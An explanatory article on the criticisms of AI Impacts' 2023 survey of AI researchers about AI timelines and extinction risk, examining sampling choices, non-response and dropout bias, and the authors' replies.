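# Criticisms of the 2023 "Thousands of AI Authors" survey and the authors' replies

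## How the survey worked and how the dispute began

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it to learn how soon researchers expect machines to match human abilities and how they think this will affect humanity. The third wave, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. At least half of them put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to something comparably bad, at 5% or more. That figure made headlines in January 2024, and several AI researchers objected to the survey, disputing the wording of the questions, the choice of whom to survey and the value of any forecast so far ahead. Katja Grace, the lead researcher of AI Impacts, and her co-authors have since replied in the press, in a peer-reviewed journal and in a methodological FAQ.

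Grace has led four waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published on 31 October 2025, before the 2024 results came out, she explains that the questions have stayed almost identical so that her team can report changes of opinion. The team has also kept an old mistake. Some respondents estimate the chance that a milestone arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years, but for one milestone the last figure is 40. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves, explains that the 40 was a slip in an earlier survey and was kept for consistency.

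In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### One researcher's path through the survey

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at the six venues, which included NeurIPS, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They sent an announcement on 10 October 2023 and the main invitation, with a private link, on 15 October. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it linked to earlier waves of the survey and gave the names and affiliations of some of the authors. It offered $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The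 team had first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the addresses and offering nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Researchers who did not respond received four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October.

The team wanted to cover many topics and keep the survey short, so the software showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If a question has 650 answers, that is usually because only about 650 people saw it, not because 2,000 others skipped it.

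Some of the survey's questions concern timing. A respondent may have to forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be reached, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) will be reached, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent also gets four narrower tasks from a list of 39, which ranges from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel.

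Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats for the timing questions. In the fixed-years framing, respondents stated how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they stated how many years would pass before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years ahead in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years ahead in the fixed-years group, although a person with a settled view could express it equally well in either format and the two forecasts should have been roughly the same. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a difference in wording or format that should not matter. Grace and colleagues used several variants of the same question largely to detect such effects.

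Every respondent must answer the overall-impact question on the third page. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is the first mention of extinction in the survey. By then, half of the respondents have already rated more everyday worries, such as misinformation and inequality.

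Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions, again chosen at random, about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Question 1 concerned AI advances in general, Question 2 human inability to control AI systems, and Question 3 AI advances within the next 100 years. Half of the respondents got Question 1, and about a quarter got each of the others.

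The researcher could have gone missing from the data at two stages, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. Ignoring the invitation is unit non-response. If people who ignore it hold different opinions from people who take part, the results have unit non-response bias, which careful question design cannot fix. Starting the survey and then skipping a question or quitting halfway is item non-response. This causes its own bias if, for example, the people who quit on seeing the word "extinction" are the ones who find the idea absurd. Item non-response is easy to measure because the software records who saw each question. With unit non-response there are no answers to inspect, so researchers have to infer the missing people's opinions from other things they know about them.

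### The headline results

For the timing questions, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to the three points each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, it reached 50% in 2060. The average curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. These dates come from averaging very different opinions, so few respondents may have held them.

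Most of the risk figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. A few very high answers raise the mean without changing the median. On the overall-impact question, for example, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact of HLMI: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
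| Question 1: AI advances in general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Question 2: human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Question 3: within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Most accounts of the survey report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Answers varied enormously, so a median of 5% does not mean that researchers agree on that figure. Individual respondents also often gave some probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

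### From the first criticisms to the FAQ

The survey series had critics before the third wave. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, their main complaint was that too few people had responded to represent the field. In 2022, only 149 people answered Question 1 and 162 answered Question 2. Partly in response to this complaint, the third wave expanded to six venues and about 20,000 invitations, which raised those two figures to 1,321 and 661.

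In January 2024 the team posted the results of the 2023 survey as a preprint, before peer review. The headlines that followed reported that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, was the same as in 2016 and 2022. Other measures of concern had fallen since 2022, with the mean dropping from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% dropping from 48% to 38%. The most newsworthy parts of the paper were the size of the sample and the HLMI forecast, which had moved thirteen years closer.

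Scientific American then published an article featuring the dispute's best-known critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thinks many of them assume the outlook of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but came to regret it because he regards the extinction questions as speculation that distracts from present harms. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was also on the mailing list but never responded, as she generally doesn't answer unsolicited requests from strangers. She and Dietterich are both unit non-respondents, but only his refusal had to do with his opinion of the questions. Mitchell instead questions who gets invited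 and who has time to take part.

The fourth critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is a communications researcher and journalist who studies how effective altruists campaign on AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement for using resources to do the most good, and parts of it prioritize existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several funders of AI Impacts belong to the movement, and Weiss-Blatt reports growing unease in the AI community about its influence. Grace replied in the same article that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

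The fuller replies did not come until October 2025, when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 survey, published the paper. Grace's FAQ followed at the end of the month. She says she wrote it to clear up misconceptions before they could affect how the 2024 results were received, and she takes some of the blame for those misconceptions because her blog post on the 2022 wave had been "terse". She thinks criticisms of the method mostly rest on misunderstandings, but she accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, that it is unclear which "extremely bad" outcomes respondents have in mind, and that some non-response bias probably remains.

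### What changed between the preprint and the journal version

Both versions use the same 2023 answers and report the same headline figures. When revising the paper, the team could therefore respond to doubts about who had answered, but could do little about objections to the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues do not attribute their additions to particular critics, but several of the additions match complaints already made by then.

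The largest addition in the journal version is its coverage of the 2022 survey, which the preprint used only as a point of comparison. The journal version reports on both surveys, with response and completion figures for each. Grace argues that dropouts cannot have distorted the results, citing the 95% of respondents who finished the 2023 survey. Her argument is good for 2023, but it does not apply to 2022, when only 73% finished (536 of 738).

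On the choice of venues, the preprint said little more than that NeurIPS and ICML authors held views very similar to those of the whole sample. The journal version adds a table comparing respondents from those two conferences with respondents from the four new venues on each milestone. The two groups' dates differ by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by less than six months for most of the narrower tasks. The largest gap, for FAOL, is 6.3 years, which is modest for a date nearly a century away. The table covers only dates, not the risk questions, which were the ones in dispute.

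Mitchell had suspected that busy senior people would be underrepresented, and a new table breaks down answers to the overall-impact question by seniority. Among all participants, 57.8% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with over 10,000. The share was 54.4% among people with five or more years in the field and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations, but researchers with the most years in the field appear somewhat less worried than the rest.

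The authors also report discarding two answers to the extinction questions because they fell outside the range from 0 to 100. Respondents were asked 17,793 timing questions, and the team discarded 568 answers as incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell over time, which is logically impossible for a milestone that stays reached. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and they are not counted among the 2,778 respondents.

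The journal version adds a section comparing the results with those of other surveys, some of which found less concern. The preprint's results section described a probability of 5% or more as a "nontrivial possibility", which the journal version changes to "at least 5% likely". The journal version also omits a sentence reporting that one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier, who were thanked in the preprint's acknowledgements, are now listed as authors. The funding statement adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Open Philanthropy, the only funder listed in the preprint.

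## Which researchers were invited

In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published a paper in 2022 at one of six venues. They looked for email addresses in the papers themselves, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and found one for 92% of these researchers. Of these addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. About 85% of the eligible researchers could therefore have read the invitation, and the 15% response rate is a share of that 85%.

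AI Impacts explains its choice of the six venues in a footnote. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are widely regarded as the top three. AAAI and IJCAI, which Grace places in "tier 1.5", cover a wider range of AI topics. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* is the field's leading journal. The 2022 survey went to only half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors because the team split its address list with another survey.

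Grace considers it a strength that her team wrote to every author it could reach, instead of picking experts itself or letting the survey spread by word of mouth. A team that picks its own experts may pick people who agree with it, perhaps without noticing, and a survey that spreads through forwarded links tends to reach the friends of the people most enthusiastic about it. The six-venue rule avoids both problems, and anyone can check it by looking up who published at NeurIPS, for example, in 2022. But someone still has to choose the venues, and this choice left out people who had not published at the six venues that year, company researchers who do not publish, and people who publish only at specialist conferences on computer vision or computational linguistics. The omission of AI ethics drew a public complaint.

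### The missing ethics conferences

Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that the survey still left out the conferences that deal explicitly with ethics. She named two, both run with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM): the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call FAccT the central venue for scholars in its area. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes it in *Technical AI Ethics* (2023) as a leading AI ethics conference.

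Mitchell's objection can be read as a prediction that the results would have been different if AI Impacts had invited these authors, or as a complaint about who counts as an expert. On the second reading, by covering only technical venues in a survey of the "top AI venues", AI Impacts treated the people who build machine-learning systems as the authorities on what AI will do to society and passed over the people who study its effects. Mitchell's wording is closer to the complaint, since she calls FAccT and AIES the "top AI venues" for AI and ethics. The prediction is easier to test because it is about numbers.

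The survey did reach some ethics researchers. Mitchell received an invitation, which under the team's rule means she had a 2022 paper at one of the six venues. Grace and colleagues do not report how many of their respondents work on ethics, and the number could be a handful or a few hundred.

The authors' main reply to doubts about the sample is that they widened it from two venues to six and the answers barely changed. They did this before Mitchell objected, in response to a different complaint, and Grace's FAQ does not mention FAccT or AIES. Still, because adding four venues barely changed the answers, there is less reason to expect that adding those two would.

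Grace points out that the 2023 answers on existential risk were similar to those from 2022, when only NeurIPS and ICML authors took part. The medians were the same, but ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so a real difference between venues could have cancelled out a real change of opinion. Opinion can also shift considerably without moving the median. On the overall-impact question, about 20% of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, and the median falls within this group. The share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points between the two waves, while the median stayed at 5%.

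The journal version's table of milestone dates allows a better comparison, because everyone in it answered in the same month. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (1,895) with people who had published only at the four new venues (1,375). These counts include the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing, so the groups that supplied forecasts were smaller. The two groups' dates were close for most milestones. Apart from the gap for full automation of labor, the largest differences are 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game and 1.3 years for telephone banking. The authors give no margins of error for these gaps, so the larger ones may be noise.

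This is fair evidence that adding the four venues did not distort the timelines, but much weaker evidence about Mitchell's objection. The table leaves out the risk questions and compares only technical venues with each other. The two groups also overlap, since more than a quarter of the NeurIPS and ICML group had also published at one of the new venues, and one would expect people who publish at the same conferences to give similar dates. A legal scholar who writes for FAccT might answer quite differently, and comparing ICLR with ICML would not show it.

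### How many ethics researchers it would take

On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of the 2,704 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. That is about 1,563 people, against 1,141 who gave a lower chance. To bring the median below 5%, the ethics researchers would have needed to add about 420 responses (1,563 minus 1,141 is 422), all below 5%. At a 15% response rate, AI Impacts would have had to send about 2,800 more invitations to working addresses.

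It is unlikely that every added respondent would answer below 5%. Each one who does closes the gap by one, and each one who doesn't widens it by one. If a share *p* of the newcomers gives 5% or more, the number needed is therefore 422 / (1 − 2*p*), which grows quickly:

| Share of newcomers giving at least 5% | Newcomers needed | Invitations needed at a 15% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 422 | about 2,800 |
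| One in four | 844 | about 5,600 |
| Two in five | 2,110 | about 14,100 |

If half or more of the newcomers gave at least 5%, no number of them would bring the median down.

The two conferences had far fewer authors than the 2,800 invitations needed in the most favorable case. dblp's *AIES 2022* (2022), the conference's page in an online bibliography of computer science, lists 77 contributed papers with 286 author entries (one name on one paper), or about 270 different people. It also lists 31 student abstracts, each with a single author. FAccT was larger, with an estimated 180 papers and 720 author entries, based on dblp's *FAccT 2022* (2022). Leaving out the student abstracts, the two conferences had about 1,000 entries between them, a little over a third of the number needed.

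The number of new people would be smaller still, because some authors have several papers, some appear at both conferences (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Aylin Caliskan, for example), and some, like Mitchell, were already on the mailing list. If all 1,000 entries were new people with working addresses and 15% of them responded, the survey would gain 150 respondents. If all 150 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of zero, the share of respondents at 5% or above would fall from 57.8% to about 55%, and the median would stay at 5%. The mean would fall from 9% to about 8.5%, and the share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 36%. For the median to fall below 5%, about 42% of the ethics authors would have had to respond, nearly three times the rate among the authors AI Impacts invited, and all of them would have had to answer below 5%.

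There is also little reason to think they would all answer that way. The FAccT list includes *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper with 30 authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. At AIES, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented a paper on current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor, and Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed AI's possible long-term impacts. Researchers can write about a risk without thinking it likely, but these researchers would not obviously dismiss the question.

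The objection therefore fails by a wide margin as a prediction about the 5% headline figure. It is stronger against the 10% median on Question 2, which asked about human inability to control AI systems. Only 51% of that question's 661 respondents answered 10% or more, about 13 more people than answered less than 10% (between 7 and 20, allowing for rounding). About a quarter of respondents got this question, so the 150 newcomers would have added about 38 answers. If fewer than about a third of those had been 10% or more, the median would have dropped below 10%. Almost any small change to the sample could have had the same effect, so the 10% on Question 2 deserves less weight than the 5% on the overall-impact question.

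The margin for the 5% headline figure might also be narrower in a later wave of the survey, because FAccT has been growing. According to Stanford HAI, FAccT accepted more than twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2021, and ten times as many as in 2018.

### Who counts as an expert

These calculations don't address the complaint that machine-learning researchers lack the expertise to predict the fate of society. If that complaint is right, a stable median shows only that the researchers agree with each other.

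Grace and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. That seems right for questions such as when a machine will be able to write a publishable machine-learning paper. But whether advanced AI turns out well for humanity also depends on other things, such as what companies, governments and armies do with it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack expertise in forecasting and in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. The respondents' publications at the six venues are not evidence of such expertise.

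Researchers who publish at FAccT study some of these factors directly. The 2022 papers cover predictive policing, tort litigation, income fairness in US tax audits and New York State's foster care system. Someone who has studied how a public agency uses a flawed algorithm knows something about AI's effects that a specialist in training methods may not. This experience is most relevant to the survey's questions about everyday harms, in which 1,345 respondents rated their concern about scenarios such as worsening inequality and biased hiring systems. It is less clearly relevant to human extinction, because there are no past cases to study and a scholar of tax audits has no more data on it than an engineer does. Mitchell's complaint therefore gives more reason to doubt that any group is expert on extinction than to prefer hers.

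If the survey's aim is to find out what technical AI researchers believe, authors at the main technical venues are the right people to ask, and their lack of training in social science is no defect. It becomes a problem when readers treat the answers as expert testimony about what will happen. Reporting in a headline that "researchers think" there is a 5% chance of extinction encourages that reading, because most people wouldn't care what researchers think about extinction unless they assumed researchers knew about the subject.

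Another objection is that the survey counts every author equally. A doctoral student who was the fifth author of one paper in 2022 got the same invitation as the head of the laboratory, and their answers have the same weight in the median. The typical respondent was fairly new to the work, with a median of five years spent in their area of AI. Answers to the overall-impact question differ only modestly by seniority, so giving senior people more weight would probably not change the headline result. But the survey cannot give more weight to people who have spent years on AI's social effects than to people who first thought about them when they opened the questionnaire. Any such weighting would require the judgments about expertise that AI Impacts set out to avoid.

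Because every response counted equally, inviting all the ethics researchers would have had little effect on the results. They would have made up less than 5% of a pool of nearly 23,000 names, and a pooled median would have hidden whatever was distinctive in their views. Surveying FAccT and AIES authors as a separate group and printing their answers beside the others would do more to address Mitchell's objection. At a 15% response rate, that would give about 150 answers to the overall-impact question, close to the 149 that AI Impacts used for its Question 1 result in 2022.

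## Who answered and who did not

About 85% of the invited researchers with working addresses did not respond. Critics have also claimed that most respondents skipped the questions about extinction. The second claim is easier to check because the survey software has records of the people who responded.

### The claim that only a handful answered

In 2023 several public figures repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the 2022 wave, in which the median answer to Question 2 was 10%. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin called the claim untrue and criticized the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others. He also recommended a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found the claim unconvincing.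 In its FAQ, AI Impacts also answers the complaint that only a handful of people took the extinction questions. The complaint is understandable, since of the 738 participants in 2022, 149 answered Question 1 and 162 answered Question 2.

Most of the 738 never saw the question they were said to have skipped, because the software assigned questions at random. Some had also quit before reaching the extinction questions. A random fifth of a group represents the whole group fairly, with some random error. The two counts are 28% and 30% of the 536 people who finished.

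In 2023, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, each answered one of the three extinction questions. AI Impacts points out in its FAQ that 97% also answered the overall-impact question. Someone who looks only at Question 3 sees that about a quarter of respondents answered it and may not notice that the rest got a similar question instead.

Small numbers do increase random error. With 149 answers, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,321 answers, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points. The means can be treated in the same way, using the standard deviations in the preprint by Grace and colleagues:

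| Question 1 | Answers | Median | Mean | 95% margin on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | ±3.5 points |
| 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | ±1.2 points |

Nine times as many people answered in 2023, and the mean moved by half a point. On Question 2, the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4% and the median stayed at 10%. The small sample was a weakness of the 2022 results, since nobody could have known then that a larger one would agree with them. But critics can no longer dismiss the extinction figures on the grounds that only 149 or 162 people supplied them.

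The claim about "half of AI researchers" has other problems. In 2023, 51% of the people who got Question 2 answered 10% or more, with a margin of about 4 points, so "half" is fair for that group. But Question 2 drew the highest answers of the four questions on extreme outcomes. On the other three, between 38% and 47% of people answered at least 10%. The claim also generalizes from respondents to all AI researchers. The margins of error above cover only random variation among people who took the survey, and would be just as narrow if everyone who disagreed had ignored the invitation.

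### Respondents who quit partway

Unanswered questions could have done little to distort the 2023 results, because 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) finished the survey. Even the question they skipped most often, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, had answers from 90% of the people who saw it.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace works out how far the dropouts could have skewed the results at worst. Grace assumes that the 5% who left early were the 5% least concerned about extinction, and that the least concerned 5% of those who remained then skipped the extinction questions. If all these people had answered, the median would be at about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers for the overall-impact question, and at about the 45th for the extinction questions. Grace reports that both of these answers are still 5%.

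The first of these can be checked against the published results. On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, so answers of 5% begin at about the 42nd percentile. The median therefore stays at 5% even in the worst case, though by a margin of only about five percentiles.

The same test changes the 2022 results much more, since 27% of respondents did not finish that survey. If those 27% were the least concerned, the true median on the extinction questions would be the answer now at about the 32nd percentile. Grace and colleagues do not report that answer, which could easily be below 5%. Of the 202 people who quit, about 179 left before answering the overall-impact question. If all of them would have given "extremely bad" outcomes less than 10%, the share of people giving at least 10% in 2022 would have been 36%, not 48%. There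 is no evidence that the quitters were all so unconcerned, and people abandon long questionnaires for many reasons. Still, dropout is a reasonable criticism of the 2022 survey, though a weak one of the 2023 survey.

These completion rates leave out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing, about 15% of everyone who opened it. They could view the first three pages without answering anything, and extinction first comes up on the third. Grace thinks many of them had probably left before that page, in which case they could not have been reacting to the mention of extinction.

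These 492 people matter because the margin on the 5% median is about 420 respondents. If all 492 had stayed and answered below 5%, the median would have fallen below 5%. If even 35 of them had given 5% or more, it would have stayed where it was. Some people surely close a survey when they see that it will take a quarter of an hour, and there is no reason to expect 93% of such people to share an opinion about extinction.

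Grace also argues from the dropouts that few people ignored the survey because they avoid questions about extinction. If many researchers avoided such questions, she reasons, many should have left when one appeared, and very few did. This is decent evidence, but it comes from people who had already started. Someone who has answered several questions and is ten minutes away from $50 has more reason to tolerate an annoying question than someone who hasn't opened the email.

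### Is 15% a low response rate?

In its FAQ, AI Impacts denies that a 15% response rate is low. Its main benchmark is Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for longer mailing lists. For lists of more than 20,000 people, the expected rate was around 10%. Grace also mentions O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers, which had a 4% response rate.

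Hamilton's analysis is a 2003 industry white paper from Tercent, and people received far more email by 2023. AI Impacts also offered each respondent $50 and sent at least four reminders, so one might expect its response rate to beat the average for a long mailing list. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a US National Research Council survey of life scientists with a response rate of 15.7%, as an example of the low rates that are common among scientists.

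All of this supports the claim that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. It does not show that the results are accurate, because a normal response rate can come with a large bias. Some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and the reason is arithmetic. For any reported share, such as the share of people giving at least 5%,

error = (fraction who did not respond) × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents).

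If the people who ignored the survey have the same opinions as the people who took it, the response rate doesn't matter. If they differ, a low response rate shifts the result by nearly the whole difference. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If the share among non-respondents were 48.6%, about nine points lower, the share among all the researchers would be 50%, and any lower share would put the median below 5%. With a 60% response rate, the same gap would have produced an error of less than four points, and the median would have stayed at 5% or higher.

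### How strong the selection would have to be

The same problem can be put in terms of how likely people are to respond. Suppose researchers above some threshold of concern are *r* times as likely to take the survey as everyone else. If a share *s* of respondents is above the threshold, the true share among all the researchers is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

For the 5% median to be at risk, *r* has to be about 1.37. That would be a fairly modest difference in response rates, with 17.4% of the researchers who give at least 5% taking the survey, against 12.7% of the others. The table applies the formula to two of the published results. In each column, the people who give at least the percentage in the heading are the more responsive group.

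| How much likelier concerned people are to respond | True share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% | True share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (as published) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times | 50% | 31% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

The low response rate is a good reason to distrust the exact figures in the first row. But even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, about one researcher in six would still give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A gap that large seems unlikely, since it would require about 34% of concerned researchers but only 11% of the rest to take the survey after getting an email that did not mention risk. People's opinions on one subject rarely affect so strongly whether they answer a general email.

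A ratio of 1.37 is harder to dismiss, so the survey is stronger evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers take extreme risks seriously than it is that the typical researcher puts the chance at 5%. If the true median is lower, it may not be much lower. Respondents favor round numbers, so if slightly less than half answered 5% or more, the median would fall to the next common answer, perhaps 2% or 3%.

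Selection could also have the opposite effect, because researchers who are very worried about AI may consider a questionnaire a waste of time or be unwilling to help predict the progress of something they want to stop. If the concerned researchers were two-thirds as likely to respond as the rest, the true share giving at least 5% would be about 67%.

### What people knew when they decided

Opinions about extinction can affect who responds only if people have some idea that the survey is about extinction, or if those opinions correlate with something else that makes people respond. The vague invitation gave them little indication of the topic. It linked to earlier waves, but AI Impacts notes that the linked pages did not put extinction first. The abstract of the 2016 paper, for example, is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones.

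Some people would have recognized the names in the email anyway, and the 2022 results had been in the news for much of 2023. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this was becoming more likely as the surveys attracted attention and more researchers took them. Grace doubts it had much effect, partly because response rates did not clearly differ in an informal 2022 trial of different logos. She also notes that the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes, when few people had heard of AI Impacts.

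There is anecdotal evidence of selection in both directions. Grace reports that people who work on existential risk from AI often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. Thomas Dietterich, by contrast, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions. If he read them by opening his own link, he may be one of the 492. He objected in particular to being asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, an assumption that the overall-impact question on the third page asks respondents to make.

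To find out how common such refusals are, AI Impacts added a link to the 2024 invitation where people could say why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people sent the survey used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Based on this poll, Grace says in the FAQ that such refusals could account for roughly 10% of non-respondents. She thinks this unlikely, and says that even then the effect on the results would be small.

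Her estimate of the effect holds if the figure is 10%. If 10% of the 15,681 non-respondents with working addresses in 2023 refused because of their opinions and would all have answered below 5%, while the other 90% resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 5% would be about 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. But two in 12 is 17%, and at 17% the share drops to just under one half. The median falls below 5% once the proportion who refused because of their opinions passes about 16%. A poll of 12 people is too small to show whether the true proportion is above or below that, since the 95% confidence interval for two out of 12 runs from about 2% to 48%. People who click on a link to explain a refusal may also have stronger opinions than those who simply delete the email.

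But people can refuse a survey on principle only if they know what it is about. Margaret Mitchell said she didn't respond because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, which seems a more likely explanation for most of the 15,681 non-respondents.

### Comparing responders with non-responders

Grace and colleagues could not ask non-respondents for their opinions, but they could look them up. They took random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders and used public information to make their best guesses about each person's gender, region, number of citations, the year they started their PhD and whether they worked in industry or academia. If the two groups had looked the same, that would have been mildly reassuring. They differed in several ways:

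- People working in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders.
- Women were 66% as common.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

The preprint describes the first two figures, like the last two, as response rates relative to the average. The difference between the two readings is small, with about 9% of industry researchers responding on one and about 10% on the other. The figure for women is rough because only about one researcher in ten was a woman and the sample of responders can have included only a few dozen women.

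These gaps change the results only if the underrepresented people would have answered differently. Industry and academic respondents had the same median of 5%, both for "extremely bad" outcomes and on the extinction questions, so the shortage of industry respondents should have little effect on the headline figure. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but bringing them up to their proper share would add only about four women to every hundred respondents. Even if all four answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall only from 57.8% to about 56%.

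Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that the underrepresentation of Asia made the results look less worrying, contrary to what critics suggest. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those with degrees from North America and Europe. These figures support the argument, but on the overall-impact question the Asian median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the other regions. The response rate also appears to cover people based in Asia, whereas the answers are grouped by where people studied, and many researchers with a first degree from China or India work in the United States.

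Margaret Mitchell guessed, in comments to Scientific American, that a survey like this tends to attract people who don't get much email or are keen to be heard, "so more junior people". The $50 payment would also attract junior people, since it means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer. The citation figures suggest that she was right about who responds.

Respondents with at least 100 citations were slightly more likely than average to give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance (62.3%, against 57.8% for everyone). The figure was close to average for those who had started a PhD by 2013 (58.5%), and lower for those who had started by 2003 (54.7%) and those with ten or more years in their current field (51.4%). If the survey had included only people with at least ten years in their field, the median would still have been 5%. Of the groups that Grace and colleagues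 list, only people with at least twenty years in the field had fewer than half giving 5% or more. They don't give the size of these groups, so the differences could partly be noise. Mitchell was also concerned that the survey would miss the wisdom of senior people, which a comparison of percentages can't measure.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. The known differences between responders and non-responders had little effect on the risk figures, but ordinary characteristics can change response rates by a third or more, and a ratio of only 1.37 between response rates would be enough to threaten the 5% median. The comparison also could not include the characteristic that matters most, the researchers' opinions about extinction, because nobody can look those up.

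### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace's best answer to this problem relies on a survey question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little", with the example of someone who can't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for someone with a particular interest in it. People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe would presumably choose "a great deal", and only 10.3% of respondents did.

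That figure limits how much respondents with a particular interest in the subject could have distorted the result. Even if all 10.3% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, removing them from the overall-impact question would leave about 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more, and the median would not change. This is a harsh test, because many people with a particular interest in the subject are neither AI safety researchers nor especially worried, and those who are still belong in a survey of the field.

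AI Impacts goes further and keeps only the people who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought. Their median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, across the three extinction questions, was also 5%. Someone who has discussed a subject a few times at most is unlikely to know who AI Impacts is or to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn people about that subject.

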